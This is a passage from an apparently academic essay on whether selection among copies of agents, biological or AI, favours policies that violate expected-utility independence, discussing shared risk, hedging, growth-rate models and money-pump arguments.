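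The same diagnosis fits the hedging variant. For a single copy, 4/11 is the chance that its coin comes up K. For the variant, 4/11 is the share of copies that follow K in that very period, alongside others that follow S and keep the total up if K's draw is bad. Neither branch is merely hypothetical. (One detail differs. With only two copies, private coins would give both people the same vaccine half the time, whereas button C always gives them different ones. In a variant with thousands of copies, the shares produced by private coins are nearly exact, so this hardly matters.)

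One reply to Dai was to choose a single strategy for all the copies together, with the constraint that copies that cannot tell their situations apart must act alike. This amounts to treating the variant as the agent. Another was that evolutionary game theory already covers such cases, with replicator frequencies in place of the probabilities of being at a location and fitness in place of utility. This substitution works within one shared state, where a variant's output is the frequency-weighted average of its copies' outputs. It fails across states because the logarithm is applied after the copies' outputs are averaged, so frequencies and probabilities enter the growth rate differently.

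Correlation can also arise between the strategies of individuals who interact. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Brian Skyrms argues that the right framework for evolutionary games with correlation is Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which evaluates an act by the probabilities of its outcomes given that one performs it. Suppose two cooperators who meet leave 3 offspring each, two defectors leave 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator leaves 4 and the cooperator none. Defection does better against either kind of partner. But if individuals meet only their own type, cooperators leave 3 offspring and defectors leave 1, so cooperation spreads.

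In the cooperation example, an individual's output depends on its partner's choice, and the partner tends to make the same choice. Under shared risk, copies that follow K have the same luck, but no copy's output depends on what another does. Correlation between partners gives no reason to hedge, because each type's expected offspring is still an ordinary average. It can, however, help a strategy that does worse against every partner, whereas shared risk alone never favours a policy that does worse in every circumstance.

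Treating the variant as the agent has a drawback, which also arises in the philosophy of biology when genes are treated as agents. In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Jonathan Birch describes the favouring of a stochastically dominated lottery as a conflict of interest between a gene and the organisms that carry it. He compares the gene to an investor who fears a shock to a whole country and persuades several companies to move abroad. The move is costly and risky for each company, but it replaces a danger that would hit them all at once with separate risks that average out across the investor's portfolio.

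Birch admits that this way of speaking is more fictional for genes than for organisms. An organism behaves flexibly and faces something like a choice between options. A gene's "choice" of a variant is shorthand for a process in which one variant displaces others. A variant of AI agents also "chooses" only in this shorthand sense, unless some operator decides for all the copies together. The variant's logarithmic utility function summarises which policy wins, and it has real content because it rules out preferring K to S. But the individual copies do the acting, and each copy's choices over its own results still violate expected-utility maximisation.

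### Ordinary maximisers with different attitudes to risk

Hedging requires 4/11 of the copies to follow K. This can happen without any copy tossing a coin if the copies have different attitudes to risk. Heller and Nehama show that a population of agents who don't randomise but differ in how strongly they dislike shared risk can grow as fast as one that follows the best randomising policy.

In their model, all the agents of a generation choose between the same two options, which change from one generation to the next. One option leaves a safe number of offspring, and the other is a gamble with the same outcome for everyone who takes it. The population grows fastest if nobody takes the gamble when its arithmetic mean is no higher than the safe number. If the gamble's harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is at least as high as the safe number, growth is fastest when everybody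 takes it. In between, growth is fastest when only some agents take it. K's arithmetic mean is 1.7 and its harmonic mean is 1 / (0.8/2 + 0.2/0.5) = 1.25, so the population should split if the safe number is 1.6.

The optimal population therefore contains a range of risk attitudes. Its least risk-averse members value any gamble at its arithmetic mean, and its most risk-averse members value it at its harmonic mean. Both extremes maximise expected utility. Heller and Nehama prove that the agents between them do not, because their degree of risk aversion changes with the gamble they face. Most individuals in the exact solution still violate expected utility.

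A simpler population comes close to the optimum with ordinary utility functions only. Each agent has the utility function

u(y) = (y^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ),

or ln y when ρ = 1, where ρ is the agent's coefficient of relative risk aversion. An agent with ρ = 0 is indifferent to risk, and one with ρ = 2 values gambles at their harmonic mean. Heller and Nehama spread ρ evenly between 0 and 2 and simulated 10.7 million choices between a randomly drawn safe option and a randomly drawn gamble. This population's growth factor was only 0.14% below the optimum. A population in which everyone had logarithmic utility, the best that agents with identical preferences can do, fell short by 2.1%, and a population of risk-neutral agents by 7.7%.

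The running example gives a similar result. An agent prefers K to S if its ρ is below about 0.61, so about 30% of an evenly spread population chooses K, compared with the ideal 36%. The resulting growth factor is 1.6188 instead of 1.6194. Heller and Nehama conjecture that more complicated preferences would require more brainpower than the last 0.14% is worth to an organism. If they are right, selection could produce a population in which any one member, tested on gambles of this kind, would look like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

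Whether a utility function can be recovered depends on which gambles the observer offers. Heller and Nehama assume that every agent is risk-neutral about independent risk, whatever its attitude to shared risk. An agent with ρ = 1 therefore values policy I at 1.7 and policy K at 1.516, even though both give it the same chances of the same numbers of successors. Each agent maximises expected utility when the observer offers only shared gambles, but no longer maximises expected utility over its own successors when independent gambles are included. Differences in risk aversion therefore explain hedging, but not the preference between identical lotteries or the choice of a stochastically dominated one.

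The result also depends on how risk aversion is inherited. In the model, all agents have the same genes, which produce different degrees of risk aversion in different individuals. If offspring inherited their parent's degree of risk aversion, the agents that chose S in the running example would outgrow those that chose K, and the hedge would disappear. So the variant's policy still randomises, but only once per copy, when it sets the copy's attitude to risk, instead of at every choice. The result also covers only one risky option per generation, and Heller and Nehama leave the choice among several shared gambles to future work.

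### Utility over whole histories

The most permissive redescription takes an outcome to be a complete history of the world, including everything the agent did. Every policy then has some utility function that fits it. For a policy that never randomises, one such function assigns 1 to each history in which the agent always acted as the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, and any departure from it yields less.

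For a randomising policy, the history also has to include the coin tosses. A utility function can then assign 1 to the histories in which a copy tossed a coin with a 4/11 chance of heads, followed K after heads and S after tails, and 0 to all others. Under this function the copy strictly prefers the optimal mix, which it could not do if its utility were relative output. But the same construction works equally well for a 9/11 chance of heads, for always following K, or for the traveller who pays for three taxi rides and ends up back in Berkeley.

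Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this kind of construction in 2018 to argue that an agent we can describe as an expected-utility maximiser need not pursue goals in any interesting sense. Because the description would fit any behaviour, we cannot use it to predict whether a variant under selection will hedge, how it will treat shared risk or whether it will survive.

This point limits how a defender of the coherence argument can reply to the evidence about shared risk. If utilities may range over whole histories, sufficiently optimised agents look like expected-utility maximisers, but so do badly optimised ones. If utilities may range only over a copy's own successors, the conclusion has content and shared risk provides counterexamples. A useful redescription has to include more than a copy's own successors but less than whole histories, and one has to fix it before looking at the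 agent's choices. Relative output is such a redescription. It predicts, for instance, that a copy will follow S if it learns that half of the others follow K, which an experimenter could check.

### Does selection produce irrational agents?

Okasha accepts the mathematics of relative output but argues that evolution is most closely linked to non-expected utility theory, a family of theories that replace the independence axiom with a weaker condition. Many of these theories still take a weighted average of utilities, but allow the weights to differ from the outcomes' true probabilities.

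Okasha's argument starts from a complaint by Maurice Allais, whose puzzle about the $1 million prize appeared earlier. Allais held that people can avoid a gamble because they dislike risk itself or because extra goods are worth less to them, and that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish the two reasons. Okasha illustrates the difference with a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson. A professional gambler can have one copy of a book or toss a coin for three copies or none, and he takes the single copy. A utility theorist concludes that he is averse to risk. The gambler protests that he gambles for a living and has no use for a second copy. Orthodox theorists reject Allais's complaint because they never took utility functions to explain preferences.

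Okasha argues that evolution can favour a certain payoff over a gamble for two distinct reasons. Suppose an animal can have 5 units of food for certain, or 1 or 9 units with equal probability. It may do better with the certain 5 because extra food brings fewer and fewer extra offspring. But even if each unit of food produces exactly one offspring, the certain 5 wins when the risk is shared, since the growth factor of the gamble is only 3. The first effect works through the average number of offspring and the second through its variation across periods. Allais wanted a theory that allowed for both effects. Non-expected utility theories do, because the utility function can represent diminishing returns while the weights represent the attitude to risk. McNamara's criterion has the same general form, since it is a weighted average of offspring numbers in which the weights are not the true probabilities.

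In *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, Michael Price and James Jones (2020) connect selection with rank-dependent expected utility. This theory orders the possible outcomes from best to worst and gives each one the weight w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing better), where w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. An agent is pessimistic if w(θ) ≤ θ for every probability θ, so that good outcomes count for less than their probabilities. In Price and Jones's model, organisms judge options by average survival or fertility, which overstates how fast a lineage grows when the environment fluctuates. A pessimistic weighting lowers the valuation, which shifts it in the right direction. In the running example, a copy with w(0.8) = 0.733 would value K at 1.6, in agreement with McNamara's weights.

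The agreement is limited. A rank-dependent agent considers only the probabilities of its own outcomes, so it must value I and K equally. Price and Jones also count it as a strength of the theory that it never recommends a stochastically dominated option, but selection can favour such an option. McNamara's weights also don't depend on how good an outcome is for the agent itself. Suppose a new option leaves 1.4 successors in the good periods for K and 2.4 in the bad ones. It leaves 1.6 on average, the same as S, and a pessimist would value it at less than that because it varies. In a population that follows the optimal mix of S and K, its value under McNamara's weights is about 1.67. The option does best when the rest of the population is doing badly, so it works as insurance, and a few copies that adopted it would raise the growth rate even though their own output fluctuates.

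Okasha's reading and Curry's both multiply p(s), r(s) and 1/r̄(s) and add up the results, so we can't choose between them from the formula alone. If we attach 1/r̄(s) to the probability, the agent seems to have distorted beliefs and a simple desire for offspring. If we attach it to the outcome, the agent has accurate beliefs and cares about its standing in the population. Choosing between the readings requires other evidence, such as what an organism can perceive and what its preferences respond to.

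Armin Schulz doubts that conclusions about fitness carry over directly to utility. In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (2014), he points out that natural selection proceeds by small improvements and can stop at a local peak, whereas the agent of economic theory picks the best of all its options. If that is right, the form of the evolutionary criterion is weak evidence about the form of an evolved creature's preferences, whether the criterion is read as expected utility or as a rival theory.

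Okasha reaches no definitive answer in his 2011 paper on whether evolution produces irrational creatures. In theory, selection could produce individuals that care about how many offspring they have relative to others and satisfy every axiom. He compares this with a prisoner's dilemma between relatives, where cooperation looks irrational if each cares only about its own payoff, but not once animals have evolved to care about their kin. Caring about relative output is harder to evolve, because an animal would have to keep track of how many offspring everyone else has. He thinks this is probably impossible for most organisms. Evolution may at best produce creatures that care about their own number of offspring, or about things like food and sex that increase it, and he concludes that violations of expected utility are then quite plausible.

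According to Birch, Okasha goes further in his 2018 book. He explains away many supposed cases of evolved irrationality by choosing a better utility function or describing the options more carefully, but holds that neither method works for preferences produced by shared risk. He also constructs a model in which a population evolves the preference reversal found in Allais's puzzle, because one pair of lotteries differs from the other in how much of the risk is shared. Taken literally, the claim that no utility function can represent these preferences conflicts with Curry's result, which the 2011 paper accepts. The claim is correct if the utility function depends only on the individual's own offspring.

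Selection may not be able to produce every policy it favours. An animal that cannot track the population's average may be no better at telling shared risks from independent ones. Birch notes that an evolved Allais reversal would require the animal to respond to some cue that correlates with the type of risk, and he regards it as an open empirical question whether animals ever do. Hedging does not require such a cue. An animal can turn white in half of all autumns without knowing anything about the rest of the population, or even that the snow falls on all of them alike, as long as it inherits a mechanism that randomises with the right probability.

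## What "favoured by selection" means and when the result holds

"Favoured by selection" can mean that a policy's variant comes to outnumber all others with a probability approaching one (dominance). It can also mean that the variant has the largest expected number of copies. The violations all depend on the dominance reading. When periods are independent, a variant's expected number of copies depends only on its mean output. By that measure, policies I and K tie, the improved K beats I, and the hedging mixture of S and K loses to plain K. An agent that maximises its own expected number of successors would rank the policies the same way, and it satisfies every axiom.

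### Dominance and expected numbers

In the comments on Robin Hanson's post *Evolved Desires*, Wei Dai gave an extreme example of the difference. In each of 3,000 periods, creatures choose between a conservative option, which leaves 100 offspring for certain, and a risky one, which leaves 1 or 1,000 with equal probability. Everyone who takes the risky option in a given period gets the same result.

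The risky option averages 500.5 offspring, so after 3,000 periods its expected number of descendants is about 10^2,098 times the conservative option's. But a typical history has 1,500 good tosses and 1,500 bad ones, which multiplies a risky lineage by 10^4,500, while a conservative lineage is always multiplied by 10^6,000. The risky lineage ends up larger only if more than 2,000 tosses are good, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^75. As with policy K, a few very lucky histories account for most of the risky lineage's expected size.

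Expected numbers average over every history that might have happened, whereas selection works within the one that does. Someone who examines the population at the end will almost certainly find conservative creatures. The coherence argument is a prediction about which agents we will find after optimisation, so dominance is the relevant criterion. (Dai set aside the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If every sequence of tosses really occurs, expected numbers may count actual creatures.)

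### Hanson, Shulman and Dai

Hanson, an economist, wanted to predict what creatures will want in a future of competing powers. He argued that selection makes them tolerant of risks that strike members of a lineage separately, but gives them logarithmic preferences over gains and losses that the whole lineage shares. Such creatures could be terrified of a global catastrophe but only mildly concerned about car accidents. Hanson (1997) had already drawn this contrast in *Evolved Preferences*, a short message that cites Robson's 1996 paper.

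Carl Shulman, in a reply that Hanson quotes, thought that competition would favour utility close to linear in a lineage's final share of resources. A 1% chance of taking the whole solar system would then be as good as getting 1% of it for certain. Shulman objected that the proof of the logarithmic result assumes infinitely many rounds, over which any repeated risk of extinction eventually wipes out a lineage. In a finite contest with a limit on growth, he expected lineages with linear utility to win.

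Hanson answered that a battle for the solar system would be only one of many events that could wipe out a lineage over the next trillion years. Even if it were the last, selection could not have shaped a special attitude to last battles, because there would have been no earlier ones. This is a good reply about what selection will have produced by then, but it doesn't show that a logarithmic attitude would do better in the final battle.

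Hanson also argued mathematically that, when there are many periods, almost any attitude to a lineage's final size leads to nearly logarithmic preferences over each period. Dai's example refutes this. If a creature values final size linearly and the periods are independent, the expected final size is the product of the expected growth factors, so the creature should take the risky option every time, however many periods there are. The example doesn't refute Hanson's claim about selection, because that claim doesn't depend on what anyone wants the final outcome to be.

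Dai instead preferred to say that selection favours behavioural strategies. Suppose all creatures that take a risky option get the same result in odd periods and independent results in even ones. Selection would then favour a creature that maximises the expected logarithm of its number of offspring in odd periods and the expected number in even ones. In nature the degree of correlation varies less regularly, so the creature's "utility function" would have to change with its estimate of how far each risk is shared. Dai thought this would no longer be recognisable as a utility function.

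Hanson replied that one can split any risk into a shared part and an independent part, and have preferences that treat the two differently. The growth-rate formula does this. But such preferences are not expected-utility preferences over a creature's own offspring, since two gambles with the same odds can get different values. Hanson and Dai largely agree about the behaviour that selection produces, but Hanson's reply does not answer Dai's objection to calling it a utility function.

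### Sinn's proof

Both relied on work by the economist Hans-Werner Sinn. In *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (2003), he proved that a population which maximises the expected logarithm of its growth factor comes to dominate any population that chooses differently. Earlier proofs had shown only that it would probably be larger, which left open whether rivals could keep a stable share.

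Let population A follow the logarithmic rule and population B some other rule. Sinn assumes that all members of a population have the same luck within a generation, that luck is independent between generations, and that no choice can cause extinction. A's expected log growth must exceed B's by at least γ + ε in every generation, where γ and ε are positive and can be as small as we like. The variance of the difference between their log growth must stay below some ceiling δ. (Sinn states the ceiling for the growth factors themselves, but the proof requires it for their logarithms.)

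After T generations, the logarithm of A's size relative to B's has a mean of at least c + (γ + ε)T, where c is its starting value, and a variance of at most δT. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean. Once T is large enough for γT + c to be positive, it gives

P(B's size / A's size ≥ e^(−εT)) ≤ δT / (γT + c)².

The right-hand side falls roughly as 1/T. A's expected lead grows in proportion to T, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of T. The probability that B shrinks exponentially relative to A therefore approaches one as T grows.

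Sinn also claimed that evolution reproduces expected-utility maximisation, including the independence axiom, and that Allais's puzzle may matter only in the laboratory. His proof doesn't support this, because it covers only shared risks. He says himself that individuals in a large gene pool can be almost neutral towards independent risks. When both kinds of risk are available, the attitudes to shared and independent risks together produce the ranking of I over S over K, which no utility function over a copy's own successors can represent.

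The proof also compares only populations whose members all choose the same way. Heller and Nehama showed that a population whose members differ in their attitudes to risk can outgrow one in which everyone follows the logarithmic rule.

### Kelly against Samuelson

Economists have had a similar dispute about long-term investment. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, trace it to John Kelly's betting rule of 1956. Kelly reasoned that over a long horizon the proportion of good and bad years hardly ever surprises anyone, so an investor should choose whatever grows fastest at the typical proportion. Paul Samuelson objected in the 1970s that most expected-utility maximisers would not do this, because very rare histories can matter enough to decide the choice. (The Samuelson who co-wrote the 2026 paper is Larry.)

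In the model of Eden and colleagues, an investor with one unit of wealth chooses a plan at the start and keeps to it for T periods. Each period's state multiplies wealth by a return that depends on the plan, so final wealth depends only on how often each state occurs. The investor maximises the expected utility of final wealth. States may depend on earlier states, but the probability of an atypical set of frequencies q must fall exponentially with T, roughly as e^(−I(q)T). The function I(q), which measures how rare those frequencies are, must be convex. The investor's average log return must also be concave in the plan, so that diversifying never lowers it.

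The main result is that only one or two sets of frequencies matter when T is large, and for most utility functions they are not the typical ones. Take an investor with a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion ρ, and let r(q) be a plan's average log return at frequencies q. The investor values the plan at the growth rate

- max over q of r(q) − I(q)/(1 − ρ), if ρ is below 1;
- min over q of r(q) + I(q)/(ρ − 1), if ρ is above 1.

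An investor therefore plans for an unusually lucky history if their risk aversion ρ is below 1, and for an unusually unlucky one if it is above 1. At ρ = 1, which is logarithmic utility, they plan for the typical history, as Kelly advised.

In the running example, policy K has bad draws in 20% of periods. A risk-neutral agent evaluates K as if they came up in about 6% of periods and arrives at a growth factor of 1.7. An agent with ρ = 2 evaluates it as if they came up in half of all periods and arrives at 1.25. Only the logarithmic agent uses the true 20%, which gives 1.516.

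Investors who strongly fear ruin and strongly hope for riches may have to consider two rare histories at once. Eden and colleagues model these investors with a utility function that is unbounded above and below. Such an investor picks the plan with the highest optimistic growth rate among those for which the fear of ruin does not outweigh the hope of growth.

This doesn't make Samuelson's investor irrational, since someone who really values final wealth linearly should accept a plan that will almost certainly disappoint. But the model also applies to population growth, with the final number of copies in place of wealth. An agent that maximises the expected final number of its copies satisfies every axiom and chooses no dominated option, yet in Dai's example it almost certainly ends up as a vanishing fraction of the population. Satisfying the axioms therefore isn't enough to survive this kind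 of selection, which is a problem for the coherence argument separate from the violations of independence.

### Short horizons and small populations

Dominance is a long-run result and may take a long time to appear. The table gives the chance that a variant outnumbers S after a given number of periods, if both start with the same large number of copies.

| Periods | K ahead of S | Hedging mixture ahead of S |
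|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 38% | 68% |
| 100 | 19% | 81% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | about 99% |

After one period K is probably ahead, because good draws are common. After 100 periods K still leads in about a fifth of runs, and S leads the hedging mixture in about a fifth of runs too. An observer who judges by a few periods could easily conclude that selection favours K. The closer two growth rates are, relative to the random variation in growth, the more periods it takes to tell them apart.

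In a small population, the variant with the higher growth rate may be lost before then. Suppose an operator starts with equal numbers of S and K, trims both in proportion to keep the total fixed, and drops a variant when less than one copy of it would remain. With a total of 100 copies, K takes over in roughly 14% of runs, although it has the lower growth rate. With 10,000 copies, K takes over in between 2% and 3% of runs.

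Sinn points out that a population with a fixed chance of extinction in every generation will eventually die out, however fast it grows. Shulman's finite contest avoids this problem only if it is short enough that the cumulative risk of extinction stays low.

### Risks that stop being shared

Dai also objected that few risks stay shared as a lineage grows, because its descendants can spread to different places and ways of life, where different things go wrong. The only exceptions he could think of were events like a supernova or an asteroid impact large enough to cause global extinction, and no amount of caution would have helped against those. If a population splits whenever it reaches a certain size, and the parts then face separate risks, each part is like a single individual facing an independent risk, so the reason for caution about shared risks largely disappears.

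Hanson's reply that one can study the shared part of a risk on its own doesn't meet this objection, because the shared part may itself shrink as the lineage grows. How much of it remains depends on how evenly the lineage spreads, as a model in Heller and Robson (2021), *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, shows.

In their simplest example, a population consists of many dynasties. In each period, a dynasty either quadruples or dies out, with equal probability and independently of the others. Each dynasty's expected size doubles every period, yet each is certain to die out eventually. With infinitely many dynasties, the actual total also doubles every period. With 1,000 dynasties, the doubling lasts for about ten periods. By then only about one dynasty is left, with about a million members and an even chance of dying out in the next period.

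Heller and Robson also simulated a milder version, with 3,000 agents in 300 dynasties. The members of a dynasty share an annual birth rate of either 0% or 2%, and 1.4% of agents die each year. Dynasties sometimes draw a new birth rate, and agents sometimes migrate to a random dynasty. The population should grow by 0.014% a year if risks average out across dynasties, and shrink by 0.4% a year if they don't.

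The outcome depended on how often agents migrated. When they migrated at one hundredth or one twentieth of the rate at which dynasties drew new birth rates, a couple of lucky dynasties came to hold most of the population, so the whole population's growth depended on their luck. Growth turned negative after a couple of thousand years, and the population died out. When agents migrated at a quarter of the rate at which dynasties drew new birth rates, no dynasty held more than about 10% of the population in a representative run, and growth was close to the rate predicted for infinitely many dynasties.

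Dai's objection therefore holds when a growing lineage keeps spreading across separate risks. But a successful lineage can also become concentrated, so that its members share the same risks again.

### Continuous time and disasters

In the running example, all copies leave their successors at the same moment, and no successor can leave its own until the next period. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes dropped this assumption in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017). In their model, the population grows continuously and faces two kinds of shared risk. Environmental variation changes birth and death rates, and natural disasters remove part of the population at once. They found that selection favours the same attitude to shared risk from environmental variation as to independent risk, and that an ordinary expected utility represents this attitude. Selection favours less tolerance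 of shared risk from disasters than of independent risk, and the part of the criterion that covers disasters is not an expected utility.

Birth rates add up over time instead of multiplying. If a whole population grows at rate λ₁ half the time and at rate λ₂ the other half, its long-run growth rate is the average of the two. The growth rate is the same if half the members reproduce at each rate at any moment and newborns draw their own rates afresh. Robson's formula takes the logarithm of the average across copies before averaging across states. Here there is no logarithm, so only a copy's overall odds matter. Selection therefore no longer favours one lottery over another that gives each copy the same odds, and hedging no longer has an advantage.

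This doesn't contradict the earlier result. Robson and Samuelson (2019) explain in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* that the two models compare shared risk with different riskless alternatives. Policy K's long-run growth is the same whether we describe it as switching between growth factors of 2 and 0.5 or between growth rates of about 0.693 and −0.693. K looks worse than a steady growth factor of 1.7, the average of its factors, but it exactly matches steady growth at a rate of 0.416, the average of its rates. The right alternative depends on how copies reproduce.

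The logarithm applies again with disasters because they act in a single step. Suppose that under one policy each copy separately has a 50% chance of surviving a disaster, while under another either 90% or 10% of all copies survive, with equal probability. A single copy has a 50% chance of survival under both. But in the long run, each disaster multiplies the number of copies by 0.5 under the first policy and by a geometric average of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 under the second. In an interview with the Wisconsin School of Business, Robatto said that earlier work had included only disasters, and he gave changes in the supply of food and water as examples of environmental variation.

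### Age and delay

Robson and Samuelson show that continuous time removes the difference between shared and independent risk only if newborns can reproduce at once. In their basic example, the death rate is the same at every age, and fertility is zero until maturity and then the same at every adult age. Shared variation in adult fertility then lowers long-run growth, while independent variation does not.

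They work from the Euler–Lotka equation, which relates a population's steady growth rate λ to the birth rate μ(a) at each age a and the chance p(a) of surviving to that age:

1 = ∫ e^(−λa) p(a) μ(a) da.

Suppose that nobody dies and that everyone reproduces at rate μ from age 1 onwards. The equation reduces to λe^λ = μ. With μ fixed at 2, the population's growth rate λ is about 0.853. If μ is 1 for a long spell and then 3 for an equally long one, the growth rates are about 0.567 and 1.050, which average only about 0.809. Without the delay, λ would equal μ, so variation in μ around the same mean would not lower average growth. The delay has the same effect as the length of a period in the original model.

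Age structure can also make a shared risk attractive. Robson and Samuelson analyse rare shared shocks to birth or death rates, and give conditions under which shocks to fertility raise growth when they affect the young and lower it when they affect the old. Shared shocks to mortality raise growth at both ages. When both fertility and survival depend on income, selection favours people who seek shared income risk when young and avoid it as they age, so one might expect them to move out of the stock market later in life.

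*The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds* (Robson and Samuelson, 2022) presents a later model in which extra consumption brings first increasing and then decreasing returns in fertility. In this model, selection can produce arbitrarily strong aversion to shared risk. So we can't assume that selection always penalises shared risk, or that the penalty is always as strong as logarithmic utility implies.

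### Inherited luck

In the models so far, successors inherit a policy but draw their own luck. Heller and Robson consider successors that also inherit their parent's luck. A child might copy a foraging technique that happens to work well at the moment, or stay where food happens to be plentiful. Each individual keeps its inherited birth rate until it draws a new one, at rate λ.

Suppose a draw gives a birth rate of 5% with probability 0.1 and 0% otherwise, and nobody dies. Without inheritance, the population grows by 0.5% a year whether the risk is shared or independent, since this is a continuous-time model like the one Robatto and Szentes studied. If children inherit their parents' birth rate and the redraw rate λ is 1% a year, the population grows by about 4.1% a year. Families with the high birth rate have more children, who inherit it, so in the long run about 82% of the population has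 it. Growth is always within λ of the highest possible birth rate, however unlikely a draw is to give that rate.

This reverses the usual aversion to risk. Selection favours a gamble on an inherited birth rate over receiving its average for certain, and favours it more when the possible rates are more spread out around that average. As Heller and Robson summarise it, correlation between parents and offspring helps growth, whereas correlation between members of the same generation can harm it. If each extra unit of resources brings fewer additional offspring than the last, selection still favours caution about most gambles over resources. But it favours gambles that offer a small enough chance of a large enough prize, which Heller and Robson suggest may help explain why people buy lottery tickets.

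Inherited luck also violates expected utility in its own way. If q(b) is the probability of drawing birth rate b, one can rearrange Heller and Robson's equation for the growth rate x (with no deaths) as

Σ q(b) × λ / (λ + x − b) = 1.

The growth rate appears inside the sum, so how much a given birth rate contributes depends on the rest of the lottery. With three or more possible birth rates, no fixed utility function reproduces the resulting ranking. Independence can therefore fail even in continuous time, without disasters or delays. In that case, however, selection favours a gamble whose results last rather than protection against a shared loss.

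### Conditions for the violation

The original violation, in which selection treats shared and independent risks differently, survives when:

- "favoured" refers to the variant that almost certainly prevails, not the one with the largest expected numbers;
- there are enough periods for differences in growth rate to outweigh luck, and enough copies for the better variant to last that long;
- part of the risk stays shared however large the variant grows;
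- shared risks cause sudden losses, or new copies need time before they can leave successors;
- agents can choose between shared and independent risks, or copies facing the same shared risk can make different choices.

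## Can policies that violate independence be exploited?

According to the coherence argument, an agent that violates independence will lose resources for nothing, and selection will then remove it. The usual way to demonstrate such a loss is a money pump, which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defines in *Money-Pump Arguments* as a situation in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Advance knowledge matters because an agent can lose to a better-informed trader without being irrational.

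The simplest money pump, like the taxi rides between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, requires circular preferences. An agent that ranks options by their long-run growth rate doesn't have them, because a series of swaps that each raise the growth rate can never lead back to where it started. Such an agent can also compare any two options. Any money pump against it therefore has to exploit its violations of independence.

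### Paying to escape a shared risk

Two of the violations derived earlier concern the choice between shared and independent risks. Suppose a trader offers to swap the shared draw of copies that follow K for I's separate draws, in exchange for 0.1 successors from each copy. A copy that accepts leaves 1.9 or 0.4 successors instead of 2 or 0.5, with the same odds, so by its own results it loses 0.1 successors and gains nothing. But the variant's growth factor rises from 1.516 to 1.6, so selection favours copies that accept.

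The trader does earn 0.1 per copy on average, but only by taking over K's draw. The trader collects 2 successors' worth of output per copy in good periods and 0.5 in bad ones, and has to hand back an average of 1.6 in either case. The copies have bought insurance, and the fee is the premium. A homeowner who insures against fire also pays more than the expected loss, and we don't usually call that exploitation.

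The preference for I over the improved version of K is the same trade with a premium of 0.05, since the improved version adds 0.05 to both of K's results. In both cases, the trader cannot sell the copies their old risk back, because the copies would take it only if they were paid. A copy can therefore violate expected-utility maximisation in these two ways without letting anyone take its resources for nothing.

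### Hammond's result

Hedging is a harder case, because the standard argument for independence applies to it directly. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post that started a long debate on LessWrong, takes the best argument for the axiom to be a result that Peter Hammond, an economist, published in 1988. Hammond considered decisions that unfold in stages and showed that independence follows from two properties:

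- Dynamic consistency: the agent later carries out the plan that it judged best at the start.
- Separability: the agent's choice at a later point depends only on what is still possible from there. (Decision theorists call this "consequentialism", but it has nothing to do with the ethical view of that name.)

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, sets out the core reasoning with a small decision tree. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a lottery between B and C to the same lottery with A in place of B. With probability p the agent gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise it gets C. Before it knows whether it will get to choose, its best plan is to choose B, because that gives it the lottery it prefers. But once it reaches the choice, C is no longer possible. Separability then requires it to choose as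 if A and B had always been the only options, so it picks A and abandons its plan. An agent that satisfies separability and carries out its plans therefore can't have these preferences.

Hedging has this structure, with S as A, K as B, S again as C, and p = 4/11. Selection favours S over K, but it favours the mixture of K and S over S alone. This violates even the weakest version of independence that Gustafsson considers, which is also the one that needs the fewest assumptions to defend. In subtler violations, an agent is indifferent between two mixtures when independence requires it to prefer one. To argue against those, Gustafsson also has to assume completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle.

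### Pumping a hedging copy

Suppose every copy starts each period on S. A trader offers each copy a coin toss that moves it to K with probability 4/11, for a fee of 0.01 successors. The mixture's growth factor is still about 1.609 after the fee, so the copies accept.

A copy whose coin comes up S makes no further payment. If the coin comes up K, the copy reconsiders, comparing K with S as separate policies (1.516 against 1.6), and pays the trader another 0.05 to go back to S. All the copies now follow S, as they would have done without the trader, but 7/11 of them have paid 0.01 and the rest have paid 0.06. This reduces the variant's growth factor to about 1.572. After 100 periods, a variant that ignored the trader would have about six times as many copies, and one that tossed its own coins and obeyed them would have about 20 times as many.

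Even if going back to S were free, the variant would lose the benefit of hedging and grow by a factor of at most 1.6 instead of 1.619. Its mistake is making the second trade, which a copy that follows its coin flip turns down. Such a copy doesn't need to make the first trade either if it has its own source of random numbers.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) gives a version of the argument that relies on regret. He imagines an agent that chooses one coin-flip lottery over another, even though the lottery it chooses gives a worse prize whichever way the coin lands. After the flip, the agent wishes it had chosen differently and will pay to undo its choice. Pruss finds the argument fairly convincing, although he believes the independence axiom is false.

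This reasoning fails when copies are hedging. A copy whose coin comes up K may wish it had S, but if every such copy switched to S, the hedge would disappear. As in Dai's vaccine puzzle, other copies actually get the other result in the same period.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

The copies that the trader exploits are naive, meaning they pick the best plan without checking whether they will carry it out. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen contrasted naive choice with two alternatives. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last decision, predicts what it will choose at each point, and makes only plans it will carry out. A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best as a whole and sticks to it, even where it would have chosen differently without a plan.

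A sophisticated copy foresees that it would go back to S after any toss, so it follows S without tossing a coin. Gustafsson designed his money pump for independence to work against this kind of agent. Suppose the trader offers, before any toss and for a fee of 0.01, a device that forces the copy to act on the result of its coin toss. Without the device, the copy will end up with S and a growth factor of 1.6. With it, the copy gets the mixture, at 1.609 after the fee. It therefore buys the device, and would pay up to about 0.019 for it, although it could have had the mixture for free by acting on the toss.

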